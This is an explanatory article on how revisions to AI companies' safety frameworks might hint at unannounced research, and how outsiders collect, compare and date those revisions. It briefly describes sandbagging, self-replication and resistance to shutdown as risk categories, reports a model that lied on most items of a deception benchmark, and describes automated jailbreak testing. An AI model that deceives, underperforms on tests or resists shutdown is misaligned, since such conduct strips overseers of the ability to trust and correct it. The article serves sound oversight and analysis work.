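# What revisions to AI companies' safety frameworks reveal about their unannounced research

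## What safety frameworks are and why people read their revisions

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company describes how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds one. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or break into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. Some companies revise their frameworks several times a year, and outsiders read the revisions closely. They reason that a company writes its rules with its own research in mind, so a new rule may be a sign of something the company has found or is building but has not announced. Anyone can check some of these guesses against later announcements.

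METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such documents in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more have since joined them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of the frameworks, counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI. Publication was voluntary at first, but California now requires it of large developers. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models and some procedure for updating the document, but only nine define levels of dangerous capability, and eight set conditions for halting a model's development.

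### From a risk to a decision

Most frameworks follow the same steps. The company names a risk category, meaning a kind of dangerous capability, and tests its models for it. It also sets a capability threshold, the level at which the danger calls for stronger protection. If a model reaches that level, the company requires safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security around its weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Someone with authority then decides whether the company may continue training the model or release it.

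OpenAI's safety framework, for example, includes biological and chemical capability as a risk category. Testing starts with automated evaluations, which can only approximate whether a model is dangerous. According to AISafety.info's *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a model that scores high enough then gets a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour.

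OpenAI then compares the results with two thresholds, High and Critical, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes in full. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what 2021 tools offered. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human involvement.

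The two thresholds also differ in when they require safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while a Critical model needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

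In the late summer of 2026, the public could follow almost all of this chain in cybersecurity. OpenAI disclosed in August that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach that threshold. Two days later it released Astra with protections against harmful cyber actions that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened.

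### The three frameworks with the longest record

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. As late as 2025 its core was a flat promise: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The current text is more conditional. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a table sets two lists against each threshold, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and one of what it recommends for the whole industry but will not bind itself to alone. There are four thresholds:

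- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon;
- substituting for the rare experts whom a team would need to develop new ones;
- holding a position of trust, with enough access and skill at subterfuge that serious sabotage becomes plausible;
- automating the research of large, top-tier teams, above all in AI itself.

Anthropic promises to publish a risk report, which assesses the risks from its models, every three to six months. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer use the report to judge whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and to decide what that means for training and release.

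OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into tracked categories and research categories. The tracked categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, for which OpenAI has mature tests and working safeguards. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Research categories could also lead to severe harm but do not yet meet those criteria, and OpenAI is still working out how the harm would happen and how to test for it. These categories include a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

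Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. To set each one, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one. The levels cover misuse by people, machine learning research, and misalignment, in which the system itself works against human control. When a model reaches the alert level in Google DeepMind's "early warning" tests, the company draws up a response plan. According to AISafety.info, Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 edition only that it might pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic used firmer language about stopping at the time. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added another type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in a note to its earlier announcement (Google DeepMind,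 2025).

The dates below come from Anthropic's version page (2026), the change log in Anthropic's policy, Google DeepMind's version list, and OpenAI's two documents, the older of which is the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

| Year | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1.0 (19 September) | Beta (18 December) | – |
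| 2024 | 2.0 (15 October) | – | 1.0 (17 May) |
| 2025 | 2.1 (31 March), 2.2 (14 May) | Version 2 (15 April) | 2.0 (4 February), 3.0 (22 September) |
| 2026 | 3.0 (24 February), 3.1 (2 April), 3.2 (29 April), 3.3 (26 May), 3.4 (8 July) | rewrite announced 18 August, no new version by early December | 3.1 (17 April) |

Anthropic's latest version still appears to be 3.4 as of early December 2026. Google DeepMind's list ended at 3.1 in late July. OpenAI has revised its framework only once in three years, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

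Version numbers are at best a rough guide to how much changed. Anthropic's 2.2 amended one footnote, while its 3.0 replaced the whole text. Companies also revise at different rates. Google DeepMind has issued a new version every seven to nine months. Anthropic first revised its framework after thirteen months, then published five versions in under five months of 2026, so almost anything else it announced that spring was bound to fall close to a revision.

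### Why outsiders read them

AI companies hold stronger models than they release. Some of the gap is delay, since a finished model goes through weeks or months of testing. Some of it comes from internal deployment, in which a company uses a model in its own work, often before releasing it to the public or without ever doing so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with its own monitoring. The gap may now be widening, at least at Anthropic. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

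Models in that gap can affect people who have never heard of them. OpenAI's August announcements followed a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios attributed the breach to an OpenAI model that was not yet public.

Most of what a company publishes about a model comes out with the model, mainly in the system card, a report on its tests and safeguards. A framework has to come earlier, because a threshold is of little use if it is written after a model has reached it. OpenAI's rule for Critical models applies even to systems that may never be released. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for signatories to define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached. A framework is therefore one of the few public texts in which a company has to write about models that nobody outside the company has seen, and it has to be specific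 enough for the company's own staff to follow.

The framework is no longer the only such text. Anthropic's risk reports cover some internal models directly, and its policy now requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already publicly analysed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has a section on its coverage of unreleased models, and its table of contents lists one system only as "Model 2". When a company publishes reports like this, readers should have less to infer from its framework, although Anthropic may still redact its reports.

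People began reading revisions this way well before 2026. The day after OpenAI published its second version, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing models it judged "high risk" if it had taken appropriate precautions, whereas previously it would not release models rated above "medium". Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, noted in a post titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had defined Critical thresholds but had not yet specified its response to them. Both were mostly examining what OpenAI had promised. Using a revision to infer what a company has in its laboratory is more ambitious and less certain.

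### Three things a reader may try to infer

Suppose a company adds a threshold for models that can carry out AI research on their own. The company may already have such a model internally, it may only expect to have one soon, or it may have committed staff and computing power to automating research and be writing rules for the result. The new text would look much the same in all three cases.

The conclusion that a company has already observed a capability is the most definite of these and the easiest to check later, because it implies that a particular model was tested on a particular date. OpenAI disclosed such an observation about Astra in August 2026, though in a separate announcement and not by changing its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported only preliminary evidence that the model "may meet" the threshold, and the firm finding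 came two weeks later.

A company that expects a capability is making a forecast. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". OpenAI had been in a similar position in June 2025, when it set out stronger safeguards as its models approached the High threshold in biology. Such forecasts may draw on private test results, or only on the trend across models already on sale, which outsiders can plot for themselves. If a forecast draws only on that trend, the revision reveals nothing secret.

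A company's chosen research direction is the hardest to infer from its framework, because frameworks mostly don't cover plans or budgets. The exceptions tend to concern safety work. Anthropic's policy commits it to "moonshot" security projects, which are unconventional attempts to protect its models against the best-resourced attackers. The company announced in April 2026 that it had launched them. None of the three frameworks sets out a comparable programme for making models more capable.

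A framework is evidence of what a company fears, or thinks it must guard against, which may be quite different from what it is trying to build. OpenAI's research categories are dangers the company is studying and working out how to measure, though the name can be misread as meaning a list of projects. The entry on sandbagging, for example, is little reason to think the company wants a model that fails tests on purpose.

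Companies want to build some of the other capabilities they fear. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from science, engineering and research, including from capabilities in its tracked categories. Customers often want the same skills that make a model dangerous in a laboratory or on a network, and Astra went on sale with its Critical rating. A risk category may therefore sometimes reflect what a company is working towards.

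A reader learns very little about a company's plans from finding automated AI research in its safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the three most common threats in the published frameworks, along with biological weapons and cyberattack. Readers are probably most tempted to see a plan in this case, because a company that automated AI research could pull ahead of its rivals. Anthropic gives more mundane reasons for testing this field before others. It says that current AI systems are well suited to the work and that the field is easier to assess than others, such as energy or robotics. Anthropic also warns that faster AI research could bring on every other danger sooner.

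## How internal findings reach the published text

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who see test results for unreleased models also handle changes to the safety framework. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives a report on the capabilities of every model the framework covers and also reviews proposed changes to the framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models and is also responsible for proposing updates to the policy. What they learn from the tests can therefore influence the published text without a leak, but it has to pass through several steps first and can be left out at any of them.

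### From a finding to a decision to rewrite

Testing can produce a finding quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded on 6 August, based on a few days of evaluating Astra and on experts' assessments, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Companies also have evidence that no outsider could collect. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, the company may judge how close it is to its thresholds for AI research partly by how much it has sped up its own AI development.

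A forecast can also count as a finding, so a company can declare a threshold met without having a model that crosses it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company either observes or expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold. Anthropic based that conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

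In the next step, threat analysis, staff work out how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI draws on its own research, academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government, and its Safety Advisory Group approves the result. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes joint work with other AI companies, through an industry nonprofit called the Frontier Model Forum, on how attackers might misuse their models. If several companies share an analysis, a threshold based on it may be weak evidence of what any one of them has found in its laboratory.

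Even a serious finding changes the text only if someone decides that the existing wording is inadequate. Often it is adequate, because companies write thresholds in advance so that they can apply them later. The pressure to rewrite comes when a framework offers no workable response. OpenAI's 2025 framework had such a gap. It required the company to halt further development for a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

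In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the signals from upcoming models called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". According to Axios, the company explained that models were approaching or reaching thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023.

Companies can also revise a framework's wording because their tests don't support it. Anthropic's 2024 review of its policy's first year found that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer the policy called for, a margin of further scaling before a model might become dangerous. Anthropic replaced the number with a more general requirement. Because the change came from a weakness in its testing methods, a reader would have been wrong to take it as a sign of a new capability.

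### What OpenAI must believe before it tracks a risk

OpenAI is unusually explicit about the five criteria a capability must meet before it becomes a tracked category. Readers can infer from each criterion's definition what OpenAI must believe about a capability it tracks.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What OpenAI must already believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | A causal path by which advanced AI could lead to severe harm | Its staff can describe the path |
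| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | It has such tests, or can build or borrow them |
| Severe | A plausible scenario with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The harm could realistically be that large |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at the same scale or cost, or with the same kind of attacker, using 2021 tools and no advanced AI | AI itself would add the danger |
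| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody has a feasible way to remedy | Waiting for the first signs of harm would be too late |

None of the five criteria requires OpenAI to believe that a model with the capability exists, so a risk could meet all of them even if the company's best model is nowhere near posing it. The second criterion reveals the most about OpenAI's internal work, because the company must have made some progress on testing before it can call a risk measurable, though it may have adopted tests that someone else built.

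OpenAI measures capabilities in its tracked categories for each release the framework covers, and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. For research categories, it promises only further study and, where feasible, public summaries. Some capabilities in the research categories, such as sandbagging, may do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks.

If OpenAI moved a capability from research to tracked, the most likely explanation would therefore be that its tests or its threat analysis had matured. A model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources is a partial exception. OpenAI lists making this capability a tracked category as a "potential response", so a test result could lead to a revision under the framework. But OpenAI also says the capability could qualify once the threat analysis is mature enough, so the revision alone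 wouldn't show whether a test result or a more mature analysis had caused it.

### Who approves a change

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, then decides. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group's participation. A board committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, doubted that any of these bodies would successfully oppose the leadership. If that is right, the published text shows which findings the chief executive was willing to act on, and the safety staff may know of others.

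OpenAI says it will review the framework at least once a year and "potentially update" it. A review can therefore end with no change, and outsiders may never learn that it took place.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its safety framework. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the date it takes effect, so it can't work under a secret version, and it must record the differences in its change log. Readers can therefore infer that whatever prompted a change happened before the new version was published, but not how long before, because Anthropic doesn't have to say when the proposal began.

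Google reviews its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, has materially weakened. The review draws on evaluation results, outside research and information that companies share in industry forums. Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" then review the updated version. Every revision so far has come less than nine months after the last version, so a revision's early arrival doesn't show whether such a weakening prompted it.

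### Why timing can carry information

A company can write a safety rule quickly, but the safeguards it requires may take months to build. In October 2024 Anthropic described the protections it was building for its next level of safeguards, ASL-3. They included tighter control over who could use a model, automated filters on questions and answers, and a procedure for responding to jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards). Seven months later, Anthropic was still adjusting which kinds of attacker the ASL-3 security standard had to stop.

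Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on 19 February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, to test its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method was meant to at least match all the outsiders who earn rewards for finding jailbreaks through Anthropic's bug bounty programme. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic finished on 6 October 2026, after seven and a half months.

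Suppose a safeguard takes seven months to build, and a company wants to release a model that needs it in December. The company has to know by May what the safeguard must do. If it publishes the requirement as soon as it decides on it, outsiders see the rule seven months before the model. A reader who sees the new rule in May can infer that the company has either begun the work or doesn't expect to need the safeguard before December, unless it is willing to delay the model. OpenAI's fifth criterion supports the same conclusion, because if the harm would be immediate or irreparable, there is no time to build the safeguard afterwards.

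This reasoning establishes when work on safeguards must start, but it is a much weaker guide to when the text must be published. OpenAI's rule is to begin that work once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before any formal determination, so the work could be well advanced before the public sees any sign of it.

Google also prepares early, setting "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment. "Where appropriate", it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. But it says it may not choose specific safeguards until a model reaches the level, because it can't always anticipate what future models will need. So Google may add a new level to its framework long before it decides on the safeguards for it.

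OpenAI had required safeguards for Critical models since at least April 2025, sixteen months before it had a model, Astra, that might need them. It released Astra about four weeks after that finding. Seven months would have been a poor estimate of either interval. OpenAI already had safeguards to build on, because it had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, and its framework requires safeguards at that level. Moving this quickly also required OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and to pause one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

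Faster development may also change what revisions reveal, because companies would base more of them on forecasts and fewer on results. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. If a model can improve faster than staff can build a safeguard, a company that wants to avoid delays has to settle its requirements before it has anything to test.

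### Where the route loses information

Companies publish their frameworks whole, but they may redact the reports that contain the evidence. OpenAI allows itself to redact or summarise its published test results, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic's grounds for redacting a risk report include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It promises to acknowledge each redaction and aims to justify it briefly, so readers can see where something is missing. Readers of a framework have no such sign of what its drafters chose to leave out. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the new risk reports as an aid to transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

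Legal considerations affect what companies put in each document. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code. That text applies only the "relevant parts" of OpenAI's approach, while the Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate documents where regulation requires something different from its policy. Google includes legal and compliance reviews in the governance of its framework. Lawyers presumably soften some sentences, though none of the companies publishes drafts that would show it. Legal duties can also lead companies to disclose information. Anthropic's November determination appeared in a filing for investors and needed no change to the policy.

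Vague wording probably keeps more information from readers than redaction does. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which Stein-Perlman thought would fit any level of danger. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It has also stopped listing the exact controls that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he would normally pay closer attention to a policy's exact text, but that this one's fundamental design principle was flexibility.

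Flexible wording may serve a company well when it can't predict what its models will do, but it makes the company's findings harder for an outsider to infer. A new sentence is compatible with more possible findings, so it is weaker evidence for any one of them. The company also needs to revise less often, because the old wording already covers its new findings.

Companies also save up changes and publish them together. OpenAI's change log of 15 April 2025 lists twelve key changes, from new risk categories to a lower priority for safety drills. Some may have reflected recent results and others a decision from a year before. Google's April 2026 list has six brief entries, including the addition of a glossary. Anthropic publishes updates more often, which makes its changes easier to date. Its version of 29 April 2026 dealt only with the Long-Term Benefit Trust's role in external review and its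 right to regular briefings, so readers can tell which change prompted the update.

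## How outsiders find changes and check them against other public records

Before inferring anything from a revision, a reader has to establish what the company changed and when. The work is mostly clerical: collecting the versions, comparing them, sorting the changes, comparing their dates with those of model releases, and then looking for other public records relevant to the inference. Mistakes are easy to make, and twice in the second half of 2026 someone announced a framework change that had not happened.

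### Collecting the versions

The companies' own pages are the best place to start. Anthropic keeps all nine versions of its policy on one page, with dated notes on what changed. METR's *Published company policies* has the same nine, so readers can still find a copy if Anthropic moves or replaces a file. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index covering many companies, also named signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not yet published a framework, such as Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Readers can look for overwritten pages in web archives such as the Wayback Machine.

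Policy databases are convenient but can leave out parts of a framework. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has unofficial plain-text copies of older frameworks, including OpenAI's 2023 beta, with a warning that footnotes and tables may be missing. Its copy of version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (2025) omits the introduction and every note. The only rule Anthropic changed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in a footnote, so a reader comparing copies without footnotes could have missed it.

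Readers also need the documents around the framework. Anthropic now sets out many of its specific plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic (2026) describes as subject to change and which it can edit without issuing a new version of the policy. On 19 October 2026 Anthropic retired a roadmap goal about upholding its constitution, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. As part of that goal, the company had checked a sample of its training data against the constitution, but it stopped doing this routinely because the checks had found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching. The policy stayed at version 3.4, so someone who followed only the policy would have missed the change.

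Google DeepMind announced version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework by editing an earlier blog post. That post, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), had introduced version 3.0 on 22 September 2025. On 17 April 2026 the company added a short passage near the end, saying that version 3.1 introduced a new kind of capability level for less extreme risks. It also put an "Updated" line at the top but kept the original date. Anyone who read only new posts would have missed the announcement, and anyone who found the post later might have dated the new levels to September 2025. Google DeepMind's list of versions gives the right date.

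### The people and tools that keep watch

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher used Watchtower's findings in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* to argue that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had evaded, ignored or weakened their own rules. Watchtower is a good way to find changes, but the Midas Project is arguing a case, so readers should check the original text before relying on its interpretation.

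AI Lab Watch, a solo project by Stein-Perlman, rates companies on their safety procedures. Its ratings can help a reader judge whether a company's practice is strong or weak, but they can't replace a record of edits. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares companies with one another, which can help a reader see whether a clause new to one company is already common among its competitors. If it is, the company may simply be catching up.

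Several automated services track a much wider range of company documents. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* has checked 56 documents from 12 AI services twice a day since November 2025, with a focus on how companies regulate the use of their products. Harvard's ASML, a social media research lab, built a Transparency Hub that detects and downloads updated policies so users can compare them over time and across companies. ConductAtlas, a commercial service, takes daily snapshots, rates the severity of each change and sends alerts.

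ConductAtlas also stores a hash with each snapshot, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file changes at all. The ConductAtlas record of Google DeepMind's framework from 11 September 2026, for example, has one hash for the archived file and another for the text extracted from it. A reader can be confident that nothing changed between two snapshots if their hashes match, but if the hashes differ, the reader still has to find out whether the difference matters.

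### Comparing two versions

Readers can start from a company's redline if it has published one, as Anthropic has for five of its eight revisions. For the others, a reader has to extract the text of both versions, remove page numbers and menus, and run a comparison program. The program lines up the passages that the versions share and marks everything else as inserted or deleted. Many programs show a moved paragraph as both a deletion and an insertion, so readers can search the new version for any sentence that seems to have disappeared.

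This method fails on a full rewrite such as Anthropic's 3.0, because almost every line differs. The reader instead has to list the commitments in the old version and look for each one in the new version and its companion documents. Version labels can also be unreliable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) has no official redline, and Anthropic hosts two files with that version number and effective date. The files may be identical, but a careful reader would compare them before using either as a baseline.

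Change logs save readers time, but the company decides what goes into them. Longterm Wiki reports that OpenAI removed a provision from its framework in April 2025 without noting it in the change log. Readers can catch an omission like that only by comparing the old and new versions.

A company's own summaries of a revision can conflict. On its web page, Anthropic described version 3.1 as making two minor updates, neither of which significantly changed the policy's substance. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic listed three changes for the same version, including one to how it uses internal feedback on its risk reports, and wrote that the new definition of the threshold for automated research involved "some substantive changes". A reader who relied on the web page might have concluded that only the wording had changed.

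The first of the two false alarms came from comparing the wrong text. On 11 August 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) reported an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company's separate document on legal compliance. It counted eight sentences, with one modified and none added or removed. The framework is far longer than that, so the tracker had evidently compared the web page that introduces it. The modified "sentence" contained a list of links headed "Keep reading", in which a new article about cyber defence had replaced an older one.

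ConductAtlas rated the change as low severity but still claimed in its summary that "the framework now leads with this cybersecurity-focused governance piece". The timing made the error more believable. OpenAI had concluded five days earlier that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and a week later it announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Anyone who had recorded the alert as a revision could later have counted it as a successful early warning, although a quick comparison of the before-and-after text would have shown that OpenAI had changed nothing in the framework.

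### Sorting the changes

Once readers have a list of real changes, they can sort them by kind, which also helps them decide where to look for more evidence. The examples below come from the change log in Anthropic's policy and from Flynn and colleagues.

| Kind of change | Example | Where to look next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk category added or removed | Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September 2025 | Research papers and new tests |
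| Threshold moved or redefined | Anthropic redefined its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 | System cards and risk reports |
| Safeguard tightened or loosened | Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 | Model releases soon afterwards |
| Scope | Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments in September 2025 | Reports on internal deployment |
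| Governance | Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews in April 2026 | Company filings and appointments |
| Wording | Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it was always free to pause development | Usually nowhere |

Some changes fit more than one row. In 2024, for example, Anthropic changed both a threshold and the safeguards attached to it. The threshold, which covered models that could copy themselves and survive independently, became a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint leads to more testing and faster preparation, whereas reaching the threshold would have automatically triggered stronger safeguards.

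Readers can tell whether a revision loosened or tightened a rule by comparing what the company may do and must do under the old and new texts. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework did both. It loosened a rule that required the company to share its full risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic must now share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest of that group receives a lightly redacted copy. The new version also requires Anthropic to tell the public when it has redacted a report. This is stricter on paper, but Anthropic notes that its previous report already did so.

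Anthropic's decision to limit access is weak evidence of an unannounced discovery. The company wrote that some information may be both important to its risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely, which could be a sign of such a discovery. But it also mentioned its growth, and any company hiring quickly might limit access in the same way.

### Dating a change against model releases

A revision can have several dates, including when it took effect, when the company published it and when an archive first captured it. Any of these may be later than the event a reader cares about. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy on how staff can report violations, but it had released the policy internally in February. On 6 October, it completed its goal on finding jailbreaks, and it removed the goal from the roadmap 13 days later. Its risk report of 14 August 2026 described the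 company's models and activities as of 15 July.

Release dates can also be misleading. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode in its Gemini 3 model. According to Gallagher, the new version scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety testing.

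A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a model card suggesting that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the public had access to Gemini 3.1 Pro before its official release, and a timeline built from announcements would date that access a week too late.

Comparing dates can also show that a company had a model above a new safety threshold when it announced the threshold. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Given the short gap, xAI almost certainly already had the model when it published the framework.

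The second false alarm was a dating error. In October 2026 a news site reported that Anthropic had just issued version 2.2 of its policy. That version took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic had issued five more since. Anthropic's page lists no revision in October 2026, and METR also shows version 3.4 as the current one. Anthropic has promised to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so the lack of an entry is good evidence that it made no revision that month.

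Anthropic did publish changes to other documents that October. *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), dated 8 October, announced a new version of the company's rules for how people may use its models, effective 12 November. Most of the changes clarified existing rules, and the update drew on patterns of misuse the company had seen in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. Those patterns came from how people had used Claude, so they didn't indicate what unreleased models could do. On 19 October the company updated its roadmap. Someone could have mistaken either change for a new safety framework, though it isn't clear how the news site made its error.

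### Looking for support in other records

Job advertisements can show that a company is putting money and staff into an area, sometimes before it has any results to publish, but they reveal little about what its models can do. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds* covered the October 2024 revision, when Anthropic was also hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling. The vacancy suggested that Anthropic was adding staff to carry out its policy, but it was not evidence that a model had crossed one of the new thresholds.

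A new set of tests is stronger evidence, because it shows that the company can measure something it has written about. Anthropic's policy included a plan to become better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounty programme. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built an automated system to do this. It compared the system with the outside participants on eight questions about biological weapons, using three generations of its filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. The result confirmed that Anthropic had carried out the plan in its policy. But the system tests safeguards, so its success doesn't show how dangerous the models behind them are.

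Research papers can confirm that a company has worked on a subject, and sometimes when. In April 2026 Anthropic's roadmap named a project on "provable inference", a way to verify that an AI's output came from a particular set of model weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, a page about the company's research on emerging risks, lists a post on progress in that field. Anthropic has since renamed the project "inference verification", so a search for the old name could miss later work. Readers can't conclude much from finding no paper, because companies don't publish all their research.

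Companies usually publish system cards with a model, so the cards are more useful for checking an inference afterwards than for making one in advance. They can also show how a company interprets its framework, even when the text hasn't changed. For example, Gallagher recounts that OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity and wrote in the introduction to the model's February 2026 system card that it was activating the associated safeguards. On page 29, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

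OpenAI argued that the framework was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Zvi and another critic, Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. Comparing versions of the framework would have revealed nothing here, because OpenAI hadn't revised the text since April 2025.

Risk reports may be more direct. Anthropic's August 2026 report has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, with separate entries for the two thresholds Anthropic had redefined. The report also covers some unreleased models, so a reader can check whether Anthropic connects a new threshold to a particular system. But Anthropic writes the reports itself and redacts parts of them.

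Company filings carry more weight than most announcements because a company can face legal action if it misleads investors. Anthropic's filing of 10 November confirms that the company judged that its threshold for automated research had been met, but not that any existing model could do the work. Companies also tend to file when the law or a share sale requires it, so the timing may have little to do with the research. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic had filed its share prospectus by late October.

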